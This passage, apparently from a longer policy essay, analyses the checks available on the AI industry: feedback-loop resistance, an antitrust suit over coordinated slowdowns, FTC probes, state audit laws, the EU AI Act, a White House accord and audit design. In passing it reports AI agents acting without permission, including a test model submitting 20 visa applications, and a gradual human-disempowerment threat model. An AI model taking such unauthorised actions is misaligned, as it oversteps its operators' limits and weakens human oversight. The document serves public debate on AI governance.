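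Early decisions can also be hard to undo. In 1846, a British law settled a long commercial struggle over the width of railway tracks, and a rule that a government adopts while the AI industry is young might last as long as that law did. Because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions, Jedlička doubts that people everywhere would lose influence in the same way or at the same speed.

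He also expects AI to divide people in their private lives. In one study he cites, children formed strong bonds with home robots within days. Other people may feel that AI systems limit their freedom and may push back to regain it, a response psychologists call reactance.

Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean the point when expectations about advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development, possibly before the AI exists.

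Jedlička overstates his case when he says that the earlier papers contain only reinforcing feedback. Kulveit and colleagues discuss how institutions correct one another, and argue that the correction shifts the burden elsewhere. They also expect automated security forces to suppress a revolt. So they disagree with Jedlička mainly about whether resistance would work. Some of his mechanisms could also strengthen the reinforcing feedback. People who are attached to an AI system will find it harder to give up, and an early decision that favours the industry is as hard to undo as one that restrains it. Jedlička accepts that his mechanisms can work in either direction. He offers them as a way to imagine more possible futures, and does not estimate how likely each one is.

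### What resistance has to achieve

Resistance must bring the loop's gain below one to break the loop. In the earlier invented example, where the gain is 1.08, responses must offset a little over 7% of each returning change. If the gain were 1.5, they would have to offset more than a third. Even a large protest offsets nothing if it doesn't change a law, contract or budget.

The historical resistance Jedlička describes had mixed results. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the textile industry kept mechanising. The farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s did better. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, whose history of the riots he cites, concluded that the machines did not return on the old scale.

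Resistance can also serve the companies it was meant to restrain, if they write the new rules or choose the inspectors. It can also come too late, as it did with Robodebt, which the courts took more than four years to stop. Jedlička concedes that a failed uprising may strengthen the existing order for decades, and that people may ignore warnings about AI.

### Employees, pauses and an antitrust suit

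In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI laboratories signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they asked the government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI development. The signatories could not enforce anything, but their statement is good evidence for the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because they work under it.

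OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training in 2026 after finding that their agents had acted without permission. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that OpenAI also delayed the launch of its newest model in late September over safety concerns. The companies could therefore still stop some of their own work. But each company chose what to stop and when to resume, so a pause would last only as long as managers thought the company could sustain it.

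On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging companies to slow down together so that safety measures could catch up. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind said the same day that they agreed. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind them, alleging an illegal deal to compete less that would reduce the value of their subscriptions. The plaintiffs cited the employees' July statement as evidence that the coordination had begun earlier. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, but argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

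Antitrust law makes it harder for the AI industry to restrain itself. A laboratory that slows down alone may lose customers to the others, while an agreement to slow down together may break the law. Antitrust scrutiny is reasonable, since such an agreement could also protect the largest companies from newcomers. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some conversations about safety. The president rejected the warning behind the request and called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

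### Federal investigations

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic each a demand, more than 50 pages long, for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. It also plans to make senior executives testify, according to a source quoted in *Scoop* (Curi, 2026).

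These demands are much stronger than a request, because the FTC can ask a court to enforce them. Its power to punish is less suited to the problem. It can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so it might penalise a company that knowingly made false claims that its agents were safe, but it would have a weaker case against one that described the danger accurately and carried on. When the FTC confirmed the inquiry, it didn't say whether it had found any violation.

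Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the day the FTC sent its demands, alleging that the company misled users about the safety of its chatbot. The states can continue even if the federal government stops investigating.

That could happen, because the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump created on 4 October to coordinate federal AI policy. Its other leaders include Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, and Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office. Kupor is a former managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm whose founders help fund Leading the Future. This kind of connection makes regulatory capture easier, though Kupor's career does not show that he will favour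 the industry. The group has until about 1 February 2027 to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

On 9 October, the Super Intelligence Force told all AI companies to notify anyone affected by an incident involving their models and to fix the problem. Anthropic had just disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls the instruction a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. But the group named no penalty in its statement for companies that ignore the instruction, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). A company also has to notice an incident before it can report it, and OpenAI was slow to notice the break-in at Hugging Face.

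The Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. It will coordinate prosecutions involving AI but also advise on laws that promote the technology "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). It also takes over the work of the department's earlier AI task force, which the president created to challenge state AI laws in court.

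### States, Europe and local councils

Concern about more powerful models and the recent break-ins helped prompt a wave of state laws on transparency and incident reporting, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Illinois also requires safety audits. California has passed SB 813 and AB 1405, which create a process for validating auditors.

Each state has dealt with half of the problem. One requires audits, but they achieve little if a developer can hire a friendly consultant to carry them out. The other has a process for validating auditors, which is of little use if nobody has to hire one. Unlike voluntary promises, these laws still apply when a developer finds them inconvenient. Congress is the main threat to them, because the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on outside audits.

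In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can demand documents, test a model, order its developer to reduce a serious risk and, if necessary, have the model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

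The EU agreed these powers in 2024, so the incidents of 2026 did not prompt them. As written, they are the strongest of these checks, but their effect depends on whether the Commission uses them. The Commission took five months to order Meta to readmit rival chatbots to WhatsApp, and proving that a model is dangerous is harder than proving that a company has shut out its competitors.

Local councils can make it harder to build the data centres that AI needs. Residents often object because of water, noise or electricity bills, whatever they think of AI. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of Project Blue, a large planned data centre. The developer, which had wanted access to city water, then redesigned the project to use less water and continued with plans to build on the same site under the county's rules. A council's refusal is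 legally binding, but the developer may move or change the project instead of abandoning it. If hundreds of councils refused, computing power would become more expensive, which would hurt AI companies more than losing a few public contracts.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories. The accord fits on one page and commits each company to four layers of control:

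- It will monitor its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure that they don't break into other systems.
- An internal team will check that these controls work and fix any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board will oversee the process and receive the auditors' reports.

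The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the accord says that as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

For now, nothing in the accord is legally binding. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and described the approach as "self-policing".

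The external auditor is the most important addition, because the other three layers consist of the company's own staff and directors. But Kumari, in *US AI accord*, points out that the accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help a company design its safety controls and then audit them, leave the most serious risks out of the audit and issue a favourable report. Desai's firm sells AI audits, so stricter standards could bring it business, but her criticism is correct because the accord contains no rule against any of this.

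### A first check, or self-regulation as policy

Supporters of the accord can point out that it commits direct competitors to the same precautions, so being careful puts each company at less of a disadvantage. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called it a significant positive step because every major American laboratory had promised several layers of audits and reviews. Board committee members who receive a written warning will also find it much harder to claim later that they did not know.

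Voluntary promises can gain some legal weight over time. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) explains that such promises can shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. After an accident, a court might ask why a developer had no external auditor when its competitors had promised to hire one. If a company publicly promised an audit and never had one, the FTC might also treat the promise as deception, though it could choose not to bring a case.

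The argument against the accord starts with Trump's earlier order in June, which told officials to set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine the most advanced models before their public release. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials met the largest AI companies at the White House in August to clarify how they would regulate such models, but kept the rules private, and that smaller laboratories objected. The accord then assigned outside examination to auditors whom the companies would choose, which Crowell & Moring describe as a move in the opposite direction from the June order.

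The president has therefore endorsed the companies' own checks as the federal government's response. This gives legislators who oppose new laws a reason to wait. The Biden administration also obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies in July and September 2023, and three years later Congress still had not passed a comprehensive AI law. Meta signed the accord but refused in July 2025 to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, which helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act.

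So far, the accord is closer to self-regulation than to an outside check, because everyone who examines a company under the accord works for that company or depends on it for payment. The case for the accord would be much stronger if an auditor published an unfavourable finding and the company delayed a product because of it.

Progress since September has mostly been in setting dates. On 3 December, officials met the six companies, which agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies also committed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. The auditors could therefore start work a month before the companies have agreed on those standards.

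### Whether public concern rose and moved policy

Americans' concern about AI rose sharply in the year after ChatGPT appeared and then levelled off. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024 and 50% in June 2025.

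Later polls used different questions, so they don't show that concern has risen since 2025. In an AP-NORC poll cited in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), 64% of Americans said that AI was developing "too fast", but someone can think that and still feel excited about using it. In NBC's November exit poll, a large majority were worried about AI harming society.

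Policy did not closely follow the rise in public concern. Concern jumped in 2023, while the FTC's demands, the reporting order and the accord all came within a few months of the break-in at Hugging Face. The incidents therefore seem to have been the more immediate cause, although officials may have reacted so quickly because they knew voters were already worried. The election may also have played a part, since soon afterwards Lori Trahan announced a version of her bill that was more favorable to state laws.

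The administration has also tried to change how people see the technology. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In a poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 53% of respondents preferred the old name and 9% the new one. Jedlička is right that people's interpretations matter, but governments can't easily control them.

### Measures that would weaken particular links

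**Independent public expertise** would make legislators and regulators less reliant on companies to explain the technology. Hiring 200 engineers at a total cost of $400,000 each per year would cost a government $80 million a year, as much as Public First Action raised for its campaigns. However, the main US federal pay scale stops at about $200,000, and the best engineers could earn far more at the companies they examine. Some would leave for those companies and take their knowledge of the government with them. The engineers would also need legal access to private models and records, and the right to publish what they find, which METR did not fully have at Anthropic.

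**The ability to change suppliers** would weaken the link between dependence and company power. A public office could keep a tenth of its work with a second supplier and test once a year whether that supplier could take over the rest. It would have to pay for two contracts and train its staff on two products. Being able to switch protects the office from dependence on one company, but not from reliance on AI in general. It can also make a supplier's safeguards easier to discard, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

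**Limits on political spending** would weaken the link between wealth and influence. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United* (2010) that limits on independent political spending violate free speech, so strict limits would need a new ruling or a constitutional amendment. Requiring non-profit groups to name their donors would be easier to pass into law, but it wouldn't stop anyone from spending. Limits would also have stopped Anthropic from giving $40 million to a group that wants stricter rules. They would not affect private meetings and technical advice, which policy experts mentioned far more often than donations in interviews with Wei and colleagues.

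**Outside audits** would help people find and correct errors that a company has missed or would rather not discuss. Desai describes a new service that combines a standard security audit with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every three months. She warns that smaller developers will be unable to take part if audits are too expensive. Rules that only large companies can afford to follow could then increase those companies' market power.

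The main weakness of audits is that the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. It found that auditors hired by factories often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

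A government could apply the same method to AI companies by charging them a fee and assigning the auditors itself. This would be harder than in Gujarat, because a second inspector can measure a chimney's smoke again, while experts still disagree about how to test whether an AI agent is safe. Few people are also both qualified to do the work and free of ties to the companies. But the government could start with simpler questions, such as whether a company's monitoring system catches misconduct that an auditor has planted in its records.
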